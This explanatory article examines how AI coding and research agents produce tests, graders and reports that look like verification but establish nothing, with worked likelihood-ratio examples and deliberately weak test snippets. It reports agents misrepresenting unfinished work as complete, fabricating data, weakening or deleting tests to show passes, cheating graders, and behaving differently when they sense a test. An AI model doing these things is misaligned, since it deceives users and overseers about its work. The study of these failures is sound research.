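# AI agents' tests, benchmarks and reports that look like verification but establish nothing

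## What makes a check evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run code, edit files and read the results. Companies and laboratories use agents to write software and do research, and the same agents often write the tests, graders, proofs and reports that should show the work is sound. Anything an agent produces, from a line of code to a finished paper, is an artifact. Some artifacts look like verification but would have come out the same even if the work had been wrong. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent's work needs a way to tell these from real checks.

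A very small program is enough to see the difference. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years that divide by 4 are leap years, except those that divide by 100, unless they also divide by 400. Suppose an agent forgets the exceptions:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The year 1900 was not a leap year, and this function returns True for it. Here are two tests that the agent might add:

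```python
assert is_leap_year(1900) == True    # copied from the function's output
assert is_leap_year(1900) == False   # worked out from the calendar rule
```

The copied test passes despite the bug, which the rule test exposes by failing. The two lines differ by one word, and a reader can't tell from their form which test is useful.

The difference is the oracle, the name testers give to whatever decides the right answer in a test, such as an expected value, a specification or a reference solution. The copied test uses the function itself as its oracle. Mughal and Bilal call such an oracle implementation-derived, and they point out that it catches later changes to the code but not a bug that is already there. The copied test can therefore help detect changes to the function, but it is no evidence that the function is correct, which is the claim most readers will take "all tests pass" to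 support.

A check therefore has value only in relation to a particular claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what somebody actually runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact but no assurance that the artefact matches the claim. In the leap-year case, "passed" is an accurate verdict on an assertion that compares the function with its own output.

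### The likelihood ratio

How far should a pass move a reader's confidence? Bayes's rule gives the answer in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false)

In an invented example, an agent has written 200 leap-year functions, 100 correct and 100 with a bug. The prior probability that any one of them is correct is therefore 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each of three different checks covers all 200 functions.

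| Check | Correct functions that pass | Buggy functions that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected values copied from the function's own output | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 50% |
| Function runs and returns True or False | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Expected values worked out from the calendar rule | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 20 | 95% |

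A ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability that a function is correct, and a ratio of 1.1 barely changes it. The ratio of 20 raises it substantially, though how much depends on the starting probability. If only one function in ten had been correct beforehand, the same pass would raise the probability to about 69%.

Nearly all of the difference between the rows comes from the buggy functions. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) centres its account of false positives in AI-assisted science on this point. Good work passes most reasonable checks, so the value of a check depends on how often bad work passes too. The paper's worked example is software that uses a brain scan to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. One check is whether the reconstruction looks realistic. Genuine reconstructions might pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, because the image generator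 makes everything look realistic, so the ratio of the pass rates is about 1.06. Another check on the same image is whether it can be used to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, for a ratio of 90.

An empty check is an artifact that somebody presents as verification even though its outcome would have been about as likely if the claim were false. The word "about" leaves the boundary vague, which is reasonable because evidence varies in strength. A likelihood ratio of 2, for example, raises a 50% prior to 67%, so a check with that ratio provides some evidence, though weak.

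In the leap-year example, the copied line fails when run against a correct function, so it does distinguish good code from bad, but it passes the bad code and fails the good. The ratio of 1 applies to the procedure that produced the line, which was to run the function and record its output. A test written this way passes for any function whose output does not vary from run to run. Once the line is in the test suite it does harm, because whoever fixes the bug will see a test break. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests pass faulty code and fail correct code. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three scientific and data-analysis code libraries and had a language model write tests from the faulty versions. Depending on the library, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code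 and failed on the correct code, while 2.4–4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

A check that always fails is as uninformative as one that always passes, because it is equally likely to fail whether the claim is true or false. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely has no reason to change that estimate. People notice a check that always fails sooner because it blocks their work, but an agent can produce one just as easily. In one experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a tester without the documented behaviour of some standard Python functions made up wrong expected values and rejected implementations that matched the real functions.

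One outcome of a check can also be stronger evidence than the other. In the table above, the test of whether the function runs at all fails for 1 correct function and 10 buggy ones, so a failure lowers the probability that the function is correct from 50% to 9%. The test is worth running, but a pass is not worth reporting as evidence that the function is correct.

Accumulating such passes doesn't help much either. Ratios multiply when the checks are independent, so ten independent passes at 1.1 would give a ratio of about 2.6, while ten copied tests would still give 1. But checks are rarely independent. For example, a function that runs without crashing on 1900 will presumably do so on 1901. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that successes that share a model or a shortcut are correlated, so the evidence levels off however many there are.

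### Controls, held-out data and gates

In practice, readers aren't told how many buggy functions pass. A control is a rough substitute for that information. It is a case whose correct verdict is known beforehand, run to see whether the check gives that verdict. For the leap-year tests, one control is a function known to be correct and another is a function with a deliberate bug. The agent writes tests for each by the same procedure. If both functions pass, the procedure does not distinguish between them.

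Programmers have long used a simple version of this. A January 2026 post on the ploeh blog about tests written by language models argues that tests work best when the programmer has seen them fail, and suggests briefly breaking the code to check that the test fails. Mutation testing automates this by breaking the code in many small ways and counting how many of the breaks the tests detect. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that a control has to go through the entire procedure, including any step where somebody picks the best of several results, or it will understate how often bad work gets through.

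Held-out data is data that the agent never sees during development and that is used only to measure the result. An agent that can read the list of test years could write a function that looks up the answers for those years and passes without implementing the rule. The same function would mostly fail on years the agent has not seen, so a pass on those years is stronger evidence that a function implements the rule.

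A gate is a condition that work must meet before it moves on, judged by something other than the agent's own word. A project's server provides a gate if it runs the rule test itself, rather than relying on the agent's report that the tests pass, and blocks the change if the test fails. Work may have to pass several gates in sequence. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents write follow-up papers to existing scientific work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which reuses their data, describes the grading as three gates: research integrity, completeness, and the standard a scientist in the field would expect. A gate is only as good as its check, so a server that reliably runs the copied test still does not enforce correctness.

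### Mistake, fabrication, reward hacking, sabotage

Several other things go wrong in agents' work, and they overlap with empty checks without being the same.

An honest mistake can be in the work, like the missing exceptions in `is_leap_year`, or in a real check. A tester who misreads the rule and expects 2000 to be an ordinary year has written a wrong test, but writing tests from the requirement still usually separates good functions from bad. Even a check with a ratio of 20 lets some bugs through, which limits its strength but doesn't make it empty.

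Fabrication is reporting a result that no run produced. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020), under *Research misconduct*, defines it for US federally supported research as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". An agent that writes "12 tests passed" without having run any has fabricated a result. If it runs twelve copied tests and reports twelve passes, the report is accurate but the tests check nothing. Both reports are worthless to the reader, but searching for a record of the run exposes only the fabrication, because the copied tests did run. Misattribution is a separate problem, in which a real number is reported as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run.

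*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work, for instance by altering the evaluation system or recovering hidden answers. Reward hacking can make a good check worthless as evidence, since an agent that has the answers will pass whether or not its work is sound. But many checks that establish nothing involve no score. The benchmark's auditors record false claims of success separately from exploit attempts.

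Deliberate sabotage is damage that an agent does on purpose, such as writing a weak test to let a known flaw through. The word "deliberate" is needed because a threat model that Anthropic published in February 2026 counts altered safety-research results as sabotage even if an AI model altered them inadvertently.

Whether a check is empty does not depend on the agent's intent. Intent does matter in an inquiry into a person's conduct, because guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity (2025) repeats that an honest error is not research misconduct, so the inquiry must decide which of the two occurred. Someone deciding whether to merge a change only needs to know whether the check supports it, and the copied test gives no evidence that the function works, whether the agent was careless, hurried by its instructions or scheming. Intent is also hard to establish. The *OWE-Bench* auditors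 treat commands as sufficient evidence and never require stated reasoning, because models reveal very different amounts of it. A check's likelihood ratio can at least be estimated with controls. Signs of deliberate sabotage are a reason to look harder at everything else the agent has done, but they do not change how much evidence the test provides.

### Effort as evidence

People who trusted a large test suite sometimes had good reason to, because its existence used to be some evidence even before anyone read it. Writing forty tests by hand takes hours, and a programmer who spends those hours has usually thought about the requirement and found a few bugs. Careful programmers produced such suites more often than careless ones, so the existence of a suite had a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1.

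A check can serve as what economists call a costly signal. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) argue that an artifact is informative about a hidden quality when it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. An agent can write forty tests in seconds whether or not the code works, so the existence of the tests is no longer evidence that it does. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour add that the availability of AI can weaken the signal even from people who did not use it, because readers cannot tell who did.

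The best measurement of such a collapse comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less did, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it predicted effort and effort predicted finished work. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study on test suites, but the same mechanism applies to them.

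Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, proposed code changes that others review before they enter a project. They conclude that a polished change, a fluent description or passing automated checks no longer reliably imply that a person understood the work. Yet 81.2% of respondents still gave high weight to testing evidence beyond "it works for me" when judging an AI-written change from a newcomer. That weight is justified if the reviewer reads the tests and finds expected values that come from the requirement. A leap-year test that expects False for 1900 is equally good evidence whether an agent wrote it in a second or a person took an hour. If the reviewer sees only that tests exist, their existence is now little evidence that a person understood the work.

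Scientific checking has also relied on accountability, which is weaker for AI agents. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, observes that earlier systems of checking assumed contributors were people whom others could question and penalize. An agent has no reputation to lose in the way a scientist does.

### What agents hand over

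A coding agent typically submits a pull request containing code, a description and often tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Among pull requests of equal size in the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent had taken part. Tests added in pull requests involving an agent also contained an oracle more often. The study leaves the relation between agents and test quality uncertain, and the presence of an oracle does not show where its expected values came from. Sometimes the agent also supplies the review. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes engineers who have the company's coding agent open the pull request and then review its own changes.

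In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Even complete records don't guarantee that the work is sound. Lee and colleagues graded 135 submissions from research agents, each consisting of a paper, its code and the execution logs. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs.

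The length of these packages makes them harder to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how informative a pass is when a reviewer can check only some of an artifact's claims. Suppose the prior probability that an artifact is reliable is 50%, an unreliable artifact contains two false claims, and the reviewer checks five claims at random and judges each correctly. With 10 claims, an unreliable artifact passes 22% of the time, and a pass raises the probability of reliability to 82%. With 80 claims, an unreliable artifact passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises the probability only to 53%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Even if all the extra claims are true, they make an unreliable artifact more likely to pass, so a pass is less informative. To reach 80% again, the reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims. A reviewer who knows where errors are likely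 could do better than random sampling, and one who sometimes misses a false claim would do worse.

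## When and why agents produce checks that establish nothing

A reviewer who can check only some of an agent's claims needs to know where the false ones are likely to be. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks unlike ordinary software engineering, and where no program could easily check the result. Greenblatt's account is based mostly on work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

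On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out, and it tended to skip the trickier ones, where a reader wouldn't immediately notice the gap. Its final message often contained a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often. Greenblatt credits most of that to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, because the skipping tends to start late in a long run. Every item on such a list may be true even when parts of the task are missing, so a reader needs to compare the list with the original instructions.

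Greenblatt also found the agents very reluctant to test a finished program end to end, by running the whole program as a user would. They preferred unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code at a time, and chose pieces they could be confident would pass. Even an explicit request for end-to-end testing produced surprisingly poor results.

Yet the agents usually admitted a gap when asked. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the agent reported the job done. When Greenblatt later asked about the broken machines, it turned out the agent had known the script failed. Another built a dataset of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions contained the answer to an intermediate step. It presented a tidy sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but named the flaw immediately when asked whether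 there were any issues. Asking "Did you complete the full instructions?" therefore takes little effort and often exposes missing work. A "yes" is less reliable than a "no", because the agents sometimes falsely said they had finished when an exit checklist required them to say so.

### A refactoring that the tests did not touch

One of Greenblatt's examples shows how a passing test suite can become an empty check without anyone writing a bad test. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to refactor (restructure) a project's code to run asynchronously, meaning that the program could work on one job while another waited. Greenblatt also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that covered the changes and included testing them.

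It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed, because the code they ran had not changed. In outline, with invented names, the result looked like this:

```python
def fetch(url): ...               # old version, which the program still calls
async def fetch_async(url): ...   # new version, which nothing calls

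def test_fetch():
    assert fetch(TEST_URL) == EXPECTED_PAGE
```

The test is reasonable for `fetch`, but it provides no evidence that the refactoring worked, since it would pass even if `fetch_async` always crashed. Making `fetch_async` crash on purpose and rerunning the tests would have revealed this in a minute.

The agent's summary called the work an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had implemented the refactoring, it said it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old functions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of this and again didn't mention the rest.

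All this is one expert's experience, on work that Greenblatt describes as unusual. The tasks were often near the limit of what the models could do, and the agents often ran for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects far fewer such problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. People had also told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks. But Anthropic has seen similar behaviour internally in a later model, Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the company's account of 886 internal sessions, in which recurring failures included skipping verification steps that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

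### Four possible causes

Greenblatt's main explanation is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. When a task is hard to check, the grader can't always distinguish complete work from work that only looks complete.

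A simplified calculation shows when this rewards the wrong thing. Suppose that an agent faces one hard part of a task. If it tries, it succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure is visible. If it skips the part and claims to have finished, the grader notices with probability *d*. Trying earns a good score with probability *p* and skipping earns one with probability 1 − *d*, so training favours skipping whenever

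1 − *d* > *p*

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task (*p* = 0.6) and the grader detects a quarter of omissions (*d* = 0.25). Skipping the work then gets a good score 75% of the time, while trying gets one only 60% of the time. If an automatic test detects 99% of omissions, skipping gets a good score only 1% of the time. Admitting the omission is as bad for the score as getting caught. Skipping has the better chance of a good score when 1 − *d* > *p*, which is most likely when the task is hard (low *p*) and difficult to check (low *d*). Greenblatt saw the most trouble on such tasks, but formed the explanation after seeing the behaviour, so the match is weak support.

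In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, went through the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. The blog reports that in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative.

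If failing tests went with low scores during training, an agent could learn to write correct code, but it could also learn to avoid writing tests that might fail. End-to-end tests are the riskiest to write, since they can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, such as a slow network, and somebody then has to investigate. Greenblatt suspects that a second penalty affected the refactoring. Developers penalize agents for editing existing tests, a common way to cheat. Deleting the old functions would have meant breaking the tests or editing them, and the agent could avoid both by leaving the old code in place.

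Agents can also produce empty checks without any bad incentive, if they base both the work and the test on the same mistaken belief. Suppose an agent believes every fourth year is a leap year. It writes the faulty function from the previous section, then uses the same rule to write a test that expects True for 1900. Although the agent didn't copy the expected value from the function's output, the test is identical to the copied one and misses the same bug.

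Or the agent may just be bad at testing. Greenblatt thinks this partly explains the poor end-to-end tests. Testing a whole program takes judgement about what could go wrong and how a user would notice. Inexperienced human programmers also tend to test the pieces that are easy to test.

### Telling the causes apart

Asking the agent directly also helps show whether it was mistaken. An agent that believes a false claim should repeat it when asked, while one that names the gap at once had access to the relevant information. But a model may take the question as a hint that something is wrong. When Greenblatt once asked for a review of sound work, the agent kept asking where the problem was. The question therefore needs a control, which is to ask it of agents that did finish the task. If they also confess to gaps, a confession is weak evidence. Even a reliable confession doesn't prove that the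 agent knew of the gap when it wrote its summary, since the question may have prompted it to check again.

Greenblatt also virtually never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its work. An agent that was merely bad at judging its own work would sometimes doubt work that was fine.

Experimenters can also change the instructions without changing the task. If the behaviour then mostly disappears, lack of skill was not the cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with honeypots, tasks that offer the agent a tempting shortcut it should not take. On one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% without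 it and 53% with it). Fable 5.2 could evidently do the task without the shortcut, and did so more often when told it was being tested. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Another experiment suggests that the agent misunderstood its task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, in an environment that contained a strong chess program. The model used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final message. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five further runs, the model never used the program and lost. It may have read "ability" to include its tools, which is a fair reading for a model trained to use them. Misunderstanding explains its failure to mention the program less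 well, although a model that thought the program was allowed may have seen nothing to report.

The most direct way to check whether an agent's code and tests share a mistaken belief is to have someone else write tests from the written requirement. If those tests catch a bug that the agent's own tests missed, and the agent defends its expected values when asked, a shared belief is the likely cause. If the agent immediately concedes that the values are wrong, it probably had the information all along.

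### Misalignment or incompetence

Greenblatt calls the behaviour misalignment, meaning that the models act on something other than what their developers and users intend. The evidence for calling it that is that in some examples the agent had the information and left it out, and that the errors nearly always made the work look better than it was. Greenblatt would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest", but suggests that the models have a loose collection of habits that made work look successful during training, and doesn't think that they have a coherent hidden goal or sabotage work on purpose.

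Many of the examples could result from incompetence rather than misalignment. An agent that relaxes the constraints of a difficult problem may not have understood why they mattered. In the refactoring example, the agent could have lost track of a large job, and Greenblatt presents the case as a mixture of both problems. Overselling is also common in human organisations, where people rarely call it anything as serious as misalignment.

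Incompetence could easily explain narrow unit tests, but it is a poor explanation for the failed setup script, because reporting an error message takes no skill. If agents test poorly because they lack skill, their testing should improve as models become more capable. If the cause is a grader that can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, a more capable model may get better at making work look finished, and the remaining failures will be concentrated in the work that is hardest to check.

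### How often it happens on impossible tasks

Impossible tasks make the behaviour easier to measure, because any claim of success must be false. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests, first without and then with an instruction not to cheat. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives these figures, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, agrees with it on the two models they have in common.

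| Model | Attempted cheating, no special instruction | Attempted cheating, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction there is little sign of progress. The figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so each may have come from 40 attempts, which would make the gap between 45% and 37.5% three attempts. The drop to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is larger and suggests that this model follows the instruction much better, so it is worth including when using this model. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to (31.6% of cases) than under a neutral prompt (24.0%).

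OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task 29% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because an agent can cheat and say so, or do nothing and claim to have finished.

For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 research tasks that an agent could not honestly complete, usually because something it needed was missing or broken. They ran seven models on each task, 231 runs in all, and labelled the results by hand. In 36 runs (15.6%), the agent committed outright misconduct, such as presenting invented data as real. The paper's headline figure of 34.2% also includes 43 runs with unsound work that fell short of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed outright misconduct in one of its 33 runs, and Kimi 2.5 Pro did so in 12.

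The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of scenario. When the task required a particular tool or protocol that the agent could not use, 20 of 21 runs had some problem, and when the data were missing, 17 of 21 did. In one scenario, the data file contained only a row of column names. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings for machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. No model tuned its method on the test data or reported only its favourable metrics, two errors that machine-learning courses warn against.

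Yang and colleagues also tested how much of this came from their own prompt, which forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. They ran the missing-data scenarios 63 times with those instructions and 63 times without.

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made up data and completed the report | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Agent made up data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

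Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the agents made up data, but it made them far more likely to admit it. If an agent with real data always delivers a report, then a report that mentions no made-up data has a likelihood ratio in favour of the data being real of about 5 with the pressure (1 divided by 0.206) and about 31 without it. An instruction such as "do not stop until the report is complete" can therefore make the report much weaker evidence, and it is easy to tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable.

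These numbers come from only three scenarios of each kind, and the researchers did the labelling themselves without measuring how well they agreed. They also write that every model made up data in all the missing-data scenarios, which doesn't fit their own count of 36 out of 63 runs.

### Checking the forecast

In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the old ones, equally hard to verify and equally autonomous. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree.

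Eight months later, the failures that are easy to measure have become much rarer. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time. The rates for three models that Anthropic had released by June were 3.7% (Opus 4.8), 4.6% (Fable 5) and 6.0% (Mythos 5). This is a large improvement, but in this test the truth is plain from the session itself. Mythos 5's low rate did not mean that its everyday reports were reliable, since its internal use at Anthropic produced the log of skipped checks and confident guesses.

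The evidence on Fable 5.2 is also mixed. peralice found that it cheated in roughly 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of the cheating runs first looked like grader errors because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent, but the numbers in the code differed from those in the descriptions in ways that mattered. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary benchmark task. peralice tentatively thinks it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

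Low rates in a developer's own tests may also make the newest models look better than they are. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). According to its system card, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and let that shape a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In peralice's honeypot, telling the model about the test reduced cheating by a factor of about five.

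Greenblatt's 45% forecast, that the behaviour would almost disappear by April 2027, now looks unlikely to come true, because a model released in November still misdescribed its own solutions. The 70% forecast may or may not come true. The newer models oversell less on tests of fixed difficulty, but the forecast is about tasks at the limit of what each model can do, and those tasks are now harder. The lower rates may not apply when someone gives Fable 5.2 a harder and longer job than anyone would have given Opus 4.5.

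## Judging tests written by coding agents

A small, faulty function is enough to show the main ways in which a test can miss a bug. The function should take a percentage off a price, but it subtracts the percentage as if it were an amount of money:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - percent    # should be price * (1 - percent / 100)
```

Ten per cent off 200 is 180, and the function returns 190. It nevertheless passes all the Python tests in the next few paragraphs.

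### Tests that pass on broken code

A test with no assertion runs the code and fails only if the code crashes:

```python
def test_discount():
    print(discounted(200, 10))
```

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined test files from five models and found more statements that print a value than assertions. A print can help while the agent is working, since the agent may notice that the value is wrong, but in a finished test suite it checks nothing.

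Some assertions accept almost any value. These would catch a function that returned nothing or a negative price, but little else:

```python
assert discounted(200, 10) is not None
assert discounted(200, 10) > 0
```

An agent can also copy the expected value from the function's output, as in the leap-year example, or repeat the function's mistake in the test:

```python
assert discounted(200, 10) == 190        # copied from the output
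assert discounted(200, 10) == 200 - 10   # same wrong formula
```

The second line is harder to spot because it looks like a calculation from the requirement. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found a case in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures deform under load. The model Kimi K3 used the same misinterpretation of a material parameter in both its program and its tests' expected results. Its own tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

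A mock is a stand-in that returns a fixed answer. Programmers use mocks to replace slow or unreliable things that their code depends on, such as a payment service. A mock that replaces the code under test makes the test worthless:

```python
with patch("shop.discounted", return_value=180):
    assert shop.discounted(200, 10) == 180
```

The expected value is right, but the mock supplies the answer and the real function never runs.

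Numerical tests usually allow a small error, and the allowance can be too generous:

```python
assert abs(discounted(200, 10) - 180) <= 25
```

The discount is only 20, so this test would pass even if the function took nothing off. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.6 Luna tested a simulation of a moving structure with a tolerance larger than the expected movement, so a structure that stayed still would have passed. The program failed all six benchmark checks.

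A test can have a correct, independent expected value and a strict comparison and still miss the bug because of its input:

```python
assert discounted(100, 10) == 90
```

A test that uses a price of 100 cannot distinguish ten per cent from ten units of money. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure by GPT-5.4 in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes 90 test-writing tasks. The model had to test a function that processes incoming mail. It chose two messages that the function had already seen, for which the right behaviour is to do nothing, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place. These assertions still held when the benchmark replaced the function's entire body with `return 0`. The reference tests used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so a function that did nothing would fail them. Checking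 already-seen messages is sensible as one case among several, but it provides no evidence that the function can process mail.

Finally, an agent can start with a good test and spoil it. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied 300 reports from a prototype system in which agents wrote and repaired tests for a company's web application. During one repair, an agent changed the first of these JavaScript lines into the second:

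```javascript
expect(value).toBe(5)
expect(value).toBeTruthy()
```

In one case, an agent changed a line in an existing test so that it accepts any number except zero. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to repair a test and then removed it, and the final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. A reviewer who reads only the finished test file can't see either change, so it helps to check what the agent altered or deleted in existing tests.

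### How common these tests are

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) is the largest count, covering 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. The researchers searched the added lines for patterns that mark an assertion. In 80.2% of the changes, they found no assertion or only weak kinds, such as a check that a value exists or that the code called a mock. Another 11.3% compared a value with an expected one, and 5.7% combined two or more of the stronger kinds of assertion.

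The search covers only the lines an agent edited, so its result doesn't mean that 80% of agents' tests are empty. If an agent edits one line of setup in a file that already has fifty good assertions, the search finds none. Newly created files avoid this problem, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also produced 65% of the pull requests, so it strongly affects the overall figure. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show that agents do worse than people. The data end in July 2025, several generations of models ago.

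A search for patterns also can't distinguish a good assertion from a bad one. The study's definitions count `discounted(200, 10) == 190` as strong because it compares a value, and `assert not is_leap_year(1900)` as weak because it doesn't, although the second is exactly the right test for the leap-year bug. The search also misses implicit oracles, as in a test meant to show that a program doesn't crash or hang. The figure is still a useful warning that the presence of a test file is little indication of what it checks.

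Hamdi and colleagues examined how agents had tested 249 programs that six models submitted as finished but that failed the benchmark's independent checks. Three language models classified what had gone wrong with the agent's own testing in each case, and a fourth settled disagreements. A case could fall into several categories.

| Problem with the agent's own checks | Cases out of 249 |
|---|---|
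| Left out relevant inputs or outputs | 182 (73.1%) |
| Relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have | 175 (70.3%) |
| Shared an error or unchecked assumption with the program | 71 (28.5%) |
| Changed the test, or its interpretation, to fit a wrong result | 30 (12.0%) |
| Changed the program after the last test | 15 (6.0%) |
| Used assertions too loose to catch meaningful errors | 11 (4.4%) |

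The blatant kinds of empty test were rare in this study. Much more often, the agent ran real checks on cases that were too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. The study leaves out correct submissions, and agents may test those just as narrowly, so it can't show how much more common these problems are when the program is wrong. The three judges also disagreed often, giving identical labels in only 104 cases.

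### What a pass is worth

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the figures needed to estimate a likelihood ratio for agents' tests. They gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in a total of 263 stages. Each agent could write and run any tests it liked. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour at each stage, and the agent never learned the result.

In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. For every 1,000 stages, that gives:

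| | Hidden tests passed | Hidden tests failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's last test run passed | 389 | 349 | 738 |
| It failed, was unclear or didn't happen | 115 | 147 | 262 |
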